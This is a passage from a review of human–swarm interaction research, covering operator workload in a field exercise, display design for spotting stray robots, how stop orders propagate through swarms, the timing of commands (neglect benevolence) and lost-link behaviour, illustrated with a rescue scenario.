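The paper states that the workload estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but also that only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates counted as overload. Both statements can be true, because the first is about how often the commanders became overloaded and the second is about how much of the time they were overloaded. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 measured shifts but produced only 377 estimates, which at five seconds each is about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. That is 3.1 per cent of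 the total. The paper's figure of 3.2 per cent comes from dividing 377 by the 11,804 estimates of normal workload instead of by all the estimates.

Those minutes of overload were spread unevenly. Four shifts had none. In another shift, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload during the 35 minutes when visitors were watching, compared with under 5 per cent during the rest of the shift.

The estimates are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure how much the commanders had to look at. They instead used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Because that value is constant, the score may miss peaks in visual work, such as when a hundred symbols start moving. One commander considered visual work the largest part of the job. Speech data were missing for six of the 12 shifts, and the noise meter kept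 failing. The physical part of the score, on the other hand, was probably too high, because stress raises heart rate and breathing.

The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33, while the software's estimates averaged 47. Ratings ten minutes apart can easily miss a two-minute peak. In one shift, the only rating due at a moment of high estimated workload was not taken because of a distraction.

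### What caused the peaks

None of the peaks lasted longer than 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

| Time | Peak | What the commander was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | Highest score, 70.2 | Finding out which robots were stuck, and whether those coming back had finished or been disabled |
| 16 November, 10:23 | 2 min 10 s | Sending out more robots, which then blocked one another |
| 16 November, 10:43 | 3 min 35 s | Working out how many robots were still active, disabled or short of battery power |
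| 17 November, 12:44 | 4 min 15 s | Trying to issue commands while the radio network and software kept failing |

Two of these peaks came from trying to find out what had happened to the robots. The longest came from equipment failure during a switch to simulated robots. So the number of robots alone does not explain when the commanders had too much to do.

The commander's choices also mattered. When many robots take off together, some block others, and commanders usually wait for the robots to sort this out themselves. On the visitors' day, the commander stepped in early and created many extra commands to get the swarm moving. Before that shift, the commander had rated their stress at seven out of seven.

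One of the two commanders said running a prepared plan was "fairly low workload", but that there was no real way to change the plan in response to new intelligence or threats. The commander had to create new plays instead, and workload often rose as they did. So workload was low partly because the commander had little to decide while the plan ran.

The same commander reported feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose the robots. In one shift, it assigned real robots to tasks meant only for simulated ones. A mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to select the simulated drones one at a time. The effort of giving a command, which should have been the same for any number of robots, now grew with each robot added. On another occasion, position reports were at least half a minute late, and the team kept assigning tasks although neither the display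 nor the control software had the robots' accurate positions.

A second commander did not clearly reduce the total load. In the shift with two commanders, the one wearing workload sensors was never overloaded and said the work had become easier. The other, whose workload nobody measured, found it harder because of the extra talk in the room and having to work out which of them had caused an event near the boundary between their areas.

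The number of working robots also changed throughout each shift as markers disabled some and the medic revived others. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* tests whether workload stays high after a swarm shrinks, and whether people cope better with small increases than with large ones. If workload does stay high, an operator who has just lost half the swarm may not yet be ready for new tasks.

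### Did the missions succeed?

Adams and colleagues write that the commanders successfully completed the missions, but they give no score for this. They do not report how many targets the swarm found and secured in each shift, or how many it missed. They also do not compare the results with those from a smaller swarm or a different interface.

The details suggest mixed results. Markers disabled many robots soon after they set out. On 17 November, older-model drones began to fall from the sky in strong wind. In the final shift, a commander ordered five drones to deal with a target that required several robots at once, and only one took off. These problems don't mean that the missions failed, since these were trials of new technology in difficult conditions. But without a measure of performance, nobody can tell whether the hundredth robot added anything, so the exercise does not provide an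 estimate of fan-out.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to other people. Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. They knew how the route planner behaved and could repair a missing display symbol during a shift. A rescue coordinator who uses such a system twice a year would not have this knowledge or skill.

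The exercise gives good evidence that an expert can send commands to about a hundred real and simulated robots for hours without long periods of overload, at least as far as the sensors could detect. Doing this in a real outdoor setting is a considerable achievement, but it is less than the title suggests, because supervising a swarm also includes noticing when it is doing the wrong thing.

### Bodily reactions to larger groups

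People with no task to perform may still react to a large group of robots. Podevijn and colleagues exposed 24 people to groups of 1, 3 and 24 small robots. They recorded the participants' heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and asked them to rate how they felt. The reactions grew stronger as the number of robots increased.

Podevijn (2017), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, explains that participants gave no commands and received no feedback so that a joystick or screen would not affect the results. The experiment therefore shows the effect of being near many moving robots without supervising them.

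*Group size*, a page from IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory where Podevijn did the research, describes the procedure. Each session lasted 45 seconds, the groups always came in order from smallest to largest, and the robots kept moving between sessions. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more time in the room. Sessions this short also cannot show whether people would get used to the robots over a three-hour shift.

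Podevijn reports that ratings of both arousal and valence (how pleasant a feeling is) rose with the number of robots in the group. If the ratings ran in the usual direction, people enjoyed the larger group more. This is a reason for caution with systems that infer overload from the body, because a raised heart rate may mean excitement rather than distress.

In other experiments for the thesis, people reported a higher workload and reacted more slowly when watching real robots than when watching simulated ones on a screen. Virtual reality produced stronger effects than a screen. The fan-out figures from Olsen and Wood and from Cummings and Mitchell come from on-screen simulations, so they may be too high for an operator who stands among the robots.

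*From One to Many* (2024) measures cognitive load, emotions and the sense of time in people managing part of a swarm of 15 robots. The other robots stand still, and the number moving changes from trial to trial. One aim is an interface that switches robots off and on to suit the person's state. In a rescue, this would make the coordinator's job easier but slow the search, and the coordinator should decide whether that is worth it.

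### Busy robots and a misread order

Fan-out depends on what counts as acceptable performance. In the maze experiments, a robot counted as active when it was moving. Olsen and Goodrich warn that such measures can be badly wrong, because a robot may move quickly toward its target and still be heading into a dead end.

A misread order has the same effect on a whole group. Suppose the rescue coordinator wants the robots to finish searching the school before moving on, but the software only makes them start there, so they begin to leave for the car park after 30 seconds. If performance is measured by rooms searched per minute, the robots still work well for 90 seconds, and the fan-out is 10. If it is measured by progress on what the coordinator wanted, the neglect time is only 30 seconds, and the fan-out is 4.

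Too much trust in the robots also inflates the figures. An operator who never questions what the robots are doing can keep more of them moving. One who checks on them and redirects them early shortens the measured activity time, and so appears to need more time per robot.

Workload scores also don't measure whether the commander has noticed a problem. When the OFFSET software assigned real robots to tasks meant for simulated ones, the commander noticed and had to choose robots by hand, which was exhausting. A commander who missed the error would have had less work and probably a lower workload score, even though drones would have been taking off near the safety crew.

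In Cummings and Mitchell's terms, the time before an operator notices that robots have misread an order is waiting time, even though the robots are working throughout it. Researchers could measure it by planting a misreading in a mission, timing how long the operator takes to notice and correct it, and repeating the test with larger groups. None of the experiments on fan-out and workload described here did this. If an operator takes twice as long to correct thirty robots as ten, the larger group may finish more work overall but less of what the operator asked for.

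## What the operator can see and understand

An operator can notice that robots have misread an order only if the display shows what they are doing wrong. A hundred robots produce too much information to show, so designers have to decide what to leave out.

### From robot data to a picture

The robots in the damaged school send telemetry, a stream of data about themselves and their surroundings, such as position, battery level and heat readings. Before the coordinator sees the data, software performs fusion, which combines data from several sensors or robots into one estimate. If two robots report warm patches two metres apart in the same classroom, the software has to work out whether they have found one person or two. If it wrongly merges the reports, the second person disappears from the map.

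Grouping shows many robots as one item, as the OFFSET interface did for robots with the same task. A summary describes the group in a few figures, such as the share of the school that has been searched. *Swarm Analytics* (2022) looks for such figures that software can compute from the robots' positions alone. An alert draws the operator's attention to a figure that has crossed a threshold.

Summaries also save radio capacity. In Walker's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2017), a display of 256 simulated robots needs three numbers per robot, or 768 per update, while a display of the swarm's centre and two ellipses needs 34.

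### Ninety-seven robots in place and three on the ambulance route

Suppose the coordinator has 100 robots at the school, all under orders to stay clear of the ambulance route. Ninety-seven are where they should be, centred on the school with a standard deviation of 10 metres from east to west. The other three are on the route, 60 metres to the east. The average position and the spread of the whole group are then

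$$\bar{x}=\frac{97\cdot 0+3\cdot 60}{100}=1.8\ \text{m},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{97\cdot 10^2+3\cdot 60^2}{100}-1.8^2}\approx 14.2\ \text{m}$$

The three stray robots move the centre by less than two metres. What the coordinator can learn about them depends on the display.

| Display | What appears | What it reveals about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot | 100 dots, three of them on the route | The order is broken, if the coordinator spots the three dots |
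| Centre | A cross 1.8 m from the middle of the school | Nothing |
| Centre and spread | An ellipse reaching about 16 m east | Nothing, because 100 robots spread a little more widely would look the same |
| Outline | A shape stretching 60 m east | At least one robot has reached the route, but not how many |
| Density map | A dark patch over the school and one pale square on the route | Depends on the colour scale, and nothing if squares with few robots stay blank |
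| Count of robots on the route | 3 | The order is broken |

A figure of "97 per cent in position" would also be correct, but the coordinator allowed no robots on the route. An average suits a goal for the whole group, such as moving the search to another building. For a limit that applies to every robot, the operator needs a count of violations or a display of the worst case.

A similar gap appears in the user study in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*. Thirty-one people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target in an arena 120 metres wide. They marked hazards for the robots to avoid and could swipe to push nearby robots. Each person completed six five-minute tasks, for 186 in total. At the end, the nearest robot was within 12 metres of the target in 98 per cent of tasks, the centre of the group in 67 per cent, and the farthest robot in only 19 per cent.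 These figures exclude robots disabled by hazards. When the hazards moved, people typically lost seven of the 20 robots.

The abstract reports that more than half of the robots reached the target in 67 per cent of tasks. That figure is for the centre, and the results put at least half of the working robots there in 85 per cent of tasks. The study tested only one interface, and the robots could search by themselves, so the results do not show how much the display helped.

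### Recognising and predicting what a swarm will do

People are good at seeing what a swarm is doing as a whole. In Walker's first experiment, 72 people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots that were gathering at a point, flocking or spreading out. Some of the robots moved at random, and Walker increased their share after a correct answer and reduced it after a wrong one. On average, people could still recognise the behaviour when 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random. Gathering was the easiest to recognise, and people who watched longer did better on flocking. Several said they let their eyes go out of focus to take in the whole pattern.

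Participants did worst on videos in which every robot moved at random, where a wrong answer meant seeing a pattern that was not there. Looking for a pattern in the whole group is also a poor way to find three stray robots, because if people can still see a flock when 85 per cent of its members ignore the rule, they will certainly see one when 3 per cent do.

Real robots may be harder to read than simulated ones. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) compares the same behaviours on three kinds of robot. In the flying swarm, the robots' directions of movement differed much less between behaviours.

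Walker's second experiment tested whether people could predict a swarm's future position from a reduced display. Twenty-six people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew the area they expected the swarm to cover at the end. Walker scored each drawing by how well it matched the area the swarm did cover:

$$A=\frac{\text{area in both the drawing and the swarm}}{\text{area in either}}$$

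| Display | What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All robots | The position and heading of each | 50.5% |
| Centre and ellipses | The centre, an ellipse around the swarm and another around its middle half | 51.2% |
| Edge robots | Up to eight robots on the edge | 45.5% |
| Spread robots | A small number of robots throughout the swarm | 46.9% |

Showing the centre and ellipses worked as well as showing every robot, and both worked better than showing a few robots. Most participants still preferred to see every robot.

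The third experiment asked 21 people to steer a flock of 256 robots past obstacles to a goal. They were slowest when they saw only the edge robots, and their times with the other three displays were similar. When Walker paused the simulation and asked which way the swarm was heading, they answered most accurately if they could see every robot. Participants ranked the spread robots as the least helpful display but did well with it, so asking operators which display they like is not enough to choose one.

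*Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes an online game in which players pushed an object to a goal using 100 simulated particles that all received the same command. Players finished fastest when they saw only the centre of the swarm, followed by the centre with the swarm's spread, then all the particles. They were slowest when they saw an outline of the swarm, because one particle stuck behind an obstacle could stretch the outline across much of the screen. In earlier results from the game, reported in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), players were fastest with the centre and spread, and again slowest with the outline.

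The times include only successful attempts of up to five minutes, so they do not show which display led more players to give up. The game also suited a summary display, because players could leave a few particles behind without penalty as long as the object reached the goal. None of these experiments tested a density map or asked people to find a few robots breaking a rule.

Marking the swarm's centre can still be useful on a display that shows every robot. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that a swarm's apparent heading biases people's judgement of where its centre is.

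### Seeing only what one robot senses

Inside a building, the operator may have no overall view of the robots. The experiment by Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues shows how much this matters. People tried to gather 25 simulated robots in an arena divided by walls. *Human-Swarm Robot Interaction with Different Awareness Constraints* (Kapellmann Zafra, 2018) reports the percentage of robots in the largest cluster after ten minutes in each trial.

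| Operators | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 untrained, one robot's sensors only | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| 16 untrained, with an overhead view in trial 1 only | 90 | 49 | 59 |
| 3 with an hour's training, one robot's sensors only | 69 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 members of the development team, one robot's sensors only | 76 | 80 | 99 |

Without an operator, the largest cluster held 42 per cent of the robots, and random commands raised this to 48 per cent.

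Using the overhead view did little to prepare people for working without it. Their results fell from 90 to 49 per cent in the next trial, when they no longer had the view, although the task and commands were the same. A coordinator who normally works from an overhead map may therefore be unable to cope when the map fails, unless they have practised without it.

Getting information also took time and effort. The operator could watch a robot's proximity sensors or request a camera image, which took about a second, but could not do both at once. To count the robots in a cluster, the operator had to stop all of them first. The trained operators and developers spent more of their time checking sensors and less moving robots than the untrained operators did. This suggests that practice teaches people what to look for, but the evidence that an hour of training is enough is weak, because only three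 people had that training and their results got worse from one trial to the next.

### Transparency and explanation

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of transparency from earlier work by Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams. A transparent swarm gives the operator easily usable information that helps them understand its intent, roles, interactions, performance, plans and reasoning. Under this definition, adding data can make a swarm less transparent if it makes the information harder to use.

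Roundtree and colleagues had one person supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to choose the best of several sites, much as honeybees choose a nest. The experiment combined two decision algorithms with two displays, one showing every drone and the other showing an abstract symbol for each group. In an earlier evaluation, the abstract display had improved performance and reduced the differences between operators of varying ability. But in this experiment, no pairing of algorithm and display was best on every measure, so designers need to test a display with the algorithm it will be used with.

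More information can also fail to improve decisions or trust. In Walker's fourth experiment, 22 people directed 32 simulated robots in a search for 100 hidden targets. One group saw the robots, the map and the number of targets found. The other group also saw lines between robots that could communicate, and a graph of the swarm's size and the targets it found over the past minute.

The group with more information did not find significantly more targets. It reported a higher workload and, in questionnaires after the trials, less trust in the swarm. Many participants called the extra information unnecessary or distracting. Walker blames the graph's position at the side of the screen and recommends drawing such information on the swarm itself, for instance as a cone that widens when the robots' headings diverge. The results do not support the dissertation's conclusion that the additions made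 performance worse. When Walker also counted targets that people had seen but not fully identified, the group with more information did slightly better, though the difference was only marginally significant.

As in the experiment by Nam and colleagues, trust was only weakly related to success. The number of targets found accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in trust during the trials, while how closely the robots' headings agreed accounted for about 19 per cent.

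Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Schneider and colleagues found that comparing alternative plans helped people correct errors but did not help them judge whether the final plan was sound. Their explanations answered a particular question with facts that people could check, such as an ambulance's speed, while Walker's graph added figures that participants had not asked for. This difference may explain why the explanations helped and the graph did not, although the two experiments also involved different tasks.

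An explanation that the operator cannot check may only make the software look accountable. Longo gives the example of a dashboard that explains a room's high priority with "85% thermal match and motion anomaly". The coordinator learns why the software ranked the room highly, but has to open the thermal image to tell whether the warm object is a child or a radiator.

### Interpretive labour

Longo uses the term interpretive labour for the work of turning icons, scores and sensor readings into an understanding of what is happening. He argues that designers do part of this work before the operator looks at the screen, by choosing the colours, map scale and alert thresholds.

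Suppose the software marks a room red when the estimated chance that it contains a person is at least 80 per cent, and leaves it grey otherwise. A room at 79 per cent then looks empty, though the evidence is almost the same as for a room at 80 per cent, which looks urgent. The coordinator still decides where to send the robots, but may never consider the grey room.

A single score can also hide the reasons for doubt. Longo cites a study in which drones measured people's heart rates remotely. The average error was 14.3 beats per minute, and the method failed in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results. If the display reduces such readings to one category and one confidence score, the operator cannot see which of these problems applies to the person on the screen. The log will record that the operator approved the category, but not how uncertain it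 was.

This account is an argument drawn from literature in philosophy, ethics and human factors. Longo did not measure how often colours or thresholds change an operator's decision. Walker's experiments support part of the argument, since people made different predictions about the same kinds of swarm behaviour when they saw different displays. The experiments do not show whether operators would decide better if they could see past the thresholds, and looking past them takes time. No one can study the raw data from a hundred robots, so some interpretation has to happen in advance. The coordinator can keep more control over that interpretation if the software shows its thresholds and lets them open the evidence behind any symbol.

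### Showing doubt and the system's reading of the order

Averaging estimates from two sensors can hide an important disagreement between them. If a thermal camera gives a 90 per cent chance that someone is in a room and a microphone gives 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, the same as if both had given 50 per cent. But a warm, silent room could contain someone unconscious, so the coordinator would probably want a robot to look inside. The display should show both estimates when they conflict.

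Small doubts about individual robots can also add up. Suppose ten robots each appear to be 5 metres outside the ambulance route, and their position errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Each has a 16 per cent chance of being over the line. The chance that at least one of them is over it is

$$1-(1-0.16)^{10}\approx 82\%$$

A map showing ten robots as dots outside the line would look safe, even though some may already be on the route. Drawing each robot as a circle the size of its likely position error would show the coordinator that possibility.

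The display should show a robot that has lost contact as a growing circle that covers everywhere the robot could have reached. If the robot can move at one metre per second and last reported 40 seconds ago, it could be anywhere within 40 metres of its last reported position. The outline that Yadav and colleagues drew around their simulated flock depends on the software having every member's position, which it would not have in a building with thick walls.

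Longo recommends asking whether a display distinguishes a casualty's measured location from a predicted one. Designers can also give uncertainty its own category. Longo describes a drone system for sorting casualties that uses "violet" when it would be unethical to declare someone dead from a distance.

The display also needs to show how the software has interpreted the order. Beside the map, it might show "School first: start there, may leave before the search is finished" and "Keep off: Street 1, set at 10:05". A coordinator who wanted the whole school searched first could spot the mistake before any robots left. The second line and the ambulances' positions on the map would help the coordinator notice that Street 1 was still off limits after the ambulances had left it.

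Alerts can use sound and touch as well as the screen. Roundtree and colleagues cite a test in which people monitored a swarm on a convoy mission while planning a robot's task, and correctly detected and recognised 99.9 per cent of the signals. This result doesn't show whether they knew what to do next, so an alert that three robots are on the ambulance route should also identify them and give the likely cause. If neighbouring robots pushed them there, the coordinator may need to give the group more room. If they have lost contact, no new command will reach them, and someone may have to warn the ambulance driver instead.

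## Correcting and stopping a swarm in motion

Suppose the coordinator sees robots on the ambulance route and orders the whole group to stop. In a swarm, most robots receive such an order from a neighbour instead of directly from the operator, so they keep moving until it reaches them.

### How a correction spreads

If 100 robots form a chain, each within radio range only of the robots next to it, a stop order that reaches the first robot immediately must be relayed 99 times to reach the last. If each relay takes half a second, the last robot receives the order after 49.5 seconds. At half a metre per second, it has travelled almost 25 metres by then.

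How long an order takes to spread depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of robots. If the operator can reach a robot in the middle of the chain, the order reaches every robot within 50 steps, or 25 seconds. In a ten-by-ten grid, an order takes 18 steps, or nine seconds, to travel between opposite corners. A broadcast that reaches every robot directly takes a single step, but thick walls may block it.

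These times assume flooding, in which every robot repeats the order unchanged. In many swarms, the operator steers a leader instead, and the other robots gradually adjust to their neighbours. A standard equation for this is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=k\left[\sum_{j\in N_i}(x_j-x_i)+b_i\,(x_L-x_i)\right]$$

Here *x*ᵢ is robot *i*'s value of the quantity the robots have to agree on, such as speed, and *x*_L is the leader's value. *N*ᵢ is the set of neighbours that robot *i* senses, *b*ᵢ is 1 if it senses the leader and 0 otherwise, and *k* is how strongly the robot corrects itself.

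The remaining difference from the leader shrinks roughly as *e*^(−*k*λ*t*). The number λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes these links, is large when many robots sense the leader and small when the network is long and thin. For a chain of *n* followers with the leader at one end,

$$\lambda=2-2\cos\frac{\pi}{2n+1}$$

With *k* = 1 per second, the slowest part of the difference takes 37 seconds to fall to 37 per cent of its original size in a chain of ten robots, including the leader, and 67 minutes in a chain of 100. It would take one second if every robot sensed the leader directly. Raising *k* speeds up agreement, but the robots have to sense and react more often to avoid overshooting. Somarakis and Baras (2013) prove that robots can still reach agreement when messages are late, at a rate that depends on the network and the longest delay.

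In a comparison from *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), flooding took 20 rounds of communication and averaging took 4,000. The survey by Kolling and colleagues reports that flooding generally gave operators better control, but that averaging worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors. A stop order should be an explicit message that every robot obeys and repeats, because with averaging, when a leader stops, its neighbours only slow down at first.

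Designers also have to define "stop" for each kind of robot. A ground robot can switch off its motors, but a drone with rotors has to hover and a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle, and none of these actions clears the ambulance route.

### When waiting gets the swarm there sooner

Fan-out calculations assume that robots do worse the longer the operator ignores them. A swarm can instead reach a new goal sooner if the operator waits before giving the next command, a property called neglect benevolence. Let *T*(τ) be the total time until the swarm settles at its new goal, counted from when the goal changes, if the operator waits for a time τ before giving the command. The swarm has the property if

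$$T(\tau)<T(0)\quad\text{for some }\tau>0$$

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, prove that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and give an algorithm for finding the best time to give a command. In one of their examples, which Sycara presents, robots in a room are moving into one formation when the operator wants another. A command after 10.0 seconds is too early, and the best time is after 20.6 seconds. In another example, an immediate command splits the swarm and only four robots reach the goal, while all of them reach it if the command is delayed.

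A simpler calculation shows how waiting can help. Suppose robots in the schoolyard are spreading from a ring with a radius of 2 metres to one of 12 metres, and the coordinator now wants a radius of 6. The robots slow down as they approach their target, so that the radius *r* changes according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-0.1\,(r-r_{\text{goal}})$$

If the coordinator gives the command immediately, the robots start slowing down for the 6-metre ring and take 36.9 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If the coordinator waits, the robots continue toward 12 metres at a higher speed and reach 6 metres after 5.1 seconds, and giving the command at that moment keeps them there.

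| Wait before the command | Radius when the command arrives | Total time to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 36.9 s |
| 3 s | 4.6 m | 29.4 s |
| 5.1 s | 6.0 m | 5.1 s |
| 7 s | 7.0 m | 30.4 s |
| 20 s | 10.6 m | 58.4 s |

Acting about two seconds before or after the best moment loses most of the benefit, and waiting 20 seconds is much worse than not waiting. The example also leaves out momentum, which would carry real robots past the ring. If the coordinator had wanted a ring of 20 metres, any wait would have lost time, because the robots would have been slowing down for the smaller ring.

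Sycara reports that swarms can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. With 30 seconds to form the 6-metre ring, the robots would fail if the operator gave the command immediately but succeed if the operator waited three seconds.

### Steering with a ten-second delay

An operator cannot time a command precisely when the radio link is slow. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time.

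Participants could tell the robots to stop, give them a heading, or switch on rules that kept them from drifting apart or crowding together. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then corrected the error by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. Each new heading brought the errors back, so the swarm needed time to settle again.

Each person worked without a delay, with a delay of ten seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

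| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity is an eigenvalue that measures how well the links hold the swarm together. The delay made participants wait longer between headings, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, but participants gave the most commands and found the most targets when they had no delay. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that waiting helps a swarm hold together than that it improves the mission. Kolling and colleagues write in a later survey that participants who gave frequent commands performed worse, but these averages do not establish that.

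The predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the targets lost to the delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the harm, because the remaining difference from the no-delay condition was not statistically significant. But with 21 participants, the test could easily have missed a small loss.

The display assumed that each robot would keep its current heading and speed, so it projected a robot moving at half a metre per second up to ten metres ahead. It could not predict a new event, such as an ambulance turning into the street. The operator would see the ambulance ten seconds late, and a stop order sent immediately would take another ten seconds to reach the robots. They would travel ten metres in those twenty seconds.

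### Can people learn when to wait?

People can learn to approximate the best moment to redirect a swarm, according to *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015). Participants watched a swarm move toward one formation and chose when to send it to another. The best moment is hard to see from the robots' movements alone, and participants could do better with displays that showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) adds that people in that study almost always gave the command too early.

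People can also learn to predict which command will work. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, participants judged whether spreading out or gathering would make a swarm cover more of an area. Their accuracy rose from 60 to 80 per cent over 50 trials.

Software could help by calculating the timing, but the aid that Li and colleagues tested only chose the behaviours, and participants had to enter how long each should last. The 11 people with the aid completed 74.2 per cent of the maps, compared with 76.6 per cent for the 10 without it. Those with the aid used it for only about a quarter of their plans, and it could take eight seconds to respond. The result provides little evidence about an aid that would simply show the operator when to send a command.

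### When the operator cannot wait

*T*(τ) measures only how soon the swarm settles, not what it does on the way, so the best moment by this measure may be too late for someone in the swarm's path. In the example of the robots in a room, the best moment comes after 20.6 seconds. If the operator sees that a child will walk in front of the robots in 12 seconds, waiting for the best moment could injure the child.

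A timing aid should therefore look for the smallest *T*(τ) only among waits that are safe:

$$\min_{\tau\ge 0}\,T(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\tau)\le h$$

Here *C*(τ) is the time when the last robot would be clear of the danger area, and *h* is the time when the person or vehicle arrives. Suppose an ambulance will reach the chain of 100 robots in 90 seconds. If the coordinator orders them off the street at once, the last robot receives the order with 40.5 seconds left and can move about 20 metres. If the coordinator waits 20.6 seconds, the last robot can move only about 10 metres, so it would still be in the ambulance's way if it needed to move 15.

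If even a short wait is unsafe, the coordinator has to act immediately and may have to accept a scattered swarm. Software can estimate how much an early command would disrupt the search, but it should not delay the command without telling the coordinator. It could show the expected benefit of waiting beside a button that sends the command immediately. The tendency to act too early is also less worrying here than a tendency to act too late, because a slow search is usually easier to correct than an injury.

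According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of Nagavalli's doctoral thesis, an adversary could change what the whole swarm agreed on by changing only when some of the robots updated their values. Someone who interferes with the timing of messages could therefore alter the result of a correction without changing its content.

### Correcting one robot, a subgroup or the whole swarm

With 97 robots searching correctly and three on the ambulance route, stopping all 100 would needlessly interrupt the 97. Correcting only the three seems better, but the operator may be unable to do that because, as Walker notes, a central user typically cannot address individual robots in a swarm.

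Even if the operator can address one robot, its neighbours may undo the correction. Suppose the operator turns a robot by 60 degrees, and the robot then averages its heading with those of five neighbours that have not turned. After one update, only 10 degrees of the turn remain. For the turn to last, the robot has to ignore its neighbours for a while, or the operator has to correct them too.

| Correction | When it fits | Main risk |
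|---|---|---|
| One robot | A single robot is stuck or in the wrong place | Its neighbours pull it back, or its team has to wait |
| A subgroup | A problem affects one area | The swarm splits, or the subgroup interferes with the rest |
| The whole swarm | The goal has changed, or the danger affects every robot | Robots that were doing the right thing also change course |

Kolling and colleagues explain that splitting a swarm into subgroups adds to the operator's work, especially if the subgroups continue to affect one another.

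An interface can let people choose the size of a correction as they go. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), pairs of people used tablets to direct eight physical robots that pushed two objects into place. A participant could move an object, a group of robots or a single robot by dragging a virtual copy on the screen. When a participant dragged an object, the robots planned how to push it to its new position. If a participant moved one robot during a joint push, the other robots in its team paused until it arrived.

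An earlier study by the same researchers found that a single operator did better when they could control both the objects and individual robots. In the later experiment, 14 pairs completed the task twice, once with all the commands available and once with fixed roles. With fixed roles, one person could only move objects toward the site, and the other could only move individual robots to position the objects precisely.

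The median time was 7.93 minutes with all the commands and 10.63 with fixed roles, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 participants, 25 preferred having all the commands. Participants who were free to choose still tended to command objects over long distances and single robots for the final adjustments, so the fixed roles gave each person the command that suited their part of the job. Patel and Pinciroli attribute the difference mainly to the forced division of labour. People with little to do became distracted, while those who could choose their work helped each other when one finished early. The experiment does not show how much a choice of commands would help on its own.

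### When robots lose contact

A robot that loses contact cannot receive any correction, so it needs instructions for that case before the mission starts. The usual choices are to hold position, return, land or continue.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Danger in the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The robot stays near its last known position | It blocks a corridor, or a hovering drone drains its battery |
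| Return | The robot may regain contact on the way, and people can recover it | Its route home crosses the ambulance route, or many drones return at once |
| Land | A drone avoids flying on without supervision | It comes down on a road or an injured person |
| Continue | The search goes on behind thick walls | The robot follows an order that the coordinator has since changed |

The best response to a lost link depends on the robot and its location. A wheeled robot can safely hold its position in an empty classroom, but one that holds in the street could block an ambulance. The coordinator could therefore set "hold" inside the buildings and "leave the street, then hold" outside. The coordinator can change these settings during the mission, but a new setting has to reach a robot before its link fails.

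Some swarms, including those that Zhou and Hunt propose, normally continue without contact with their operators. Kolling and colleagues describe waterway-monitoring robots that could exchange data with their operators only when they surfaced, so any correction had to wait until then. Continuing is reasonable if the order is likely to remain valid until contact returns.

If a robot in the middle of a relay chain flies home, every robot beyond it may lose its link to the operator. If those robots also have instructions to return when they lose the link, a single fault could end the search in that part of the building. A robot that relays messages may therefore need to hold its position when the others return.

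Robots commonly detect a lost link by listening for a regular signal and starting a timer when it stops. With a ten-second timer, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels five metres before it reacts. A shorter timer reduces that distance but triggers more false alarms when robots pass behind walls.

The same method can make stopping more reliable. Robots can be programmed to move only while they hold an unexpired permission, rather than until a stop order arrives. If every permission expires at 10:15:00 and the robots' clocks agree, any robot that hasn't received a new permission stops then, even if it is out of contact. But a radio failure or jamming can then halt the entire mission.

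Once contact returns, the robots need a rule for old messages. An order to enter the second building may arrive ten minutes late, after the building has become unsafe. Each order should state when it was given and when it expires. Robots should also confirm a stop order so that the coordinator knows which of them may still be moving.

### Several operators, one swarm

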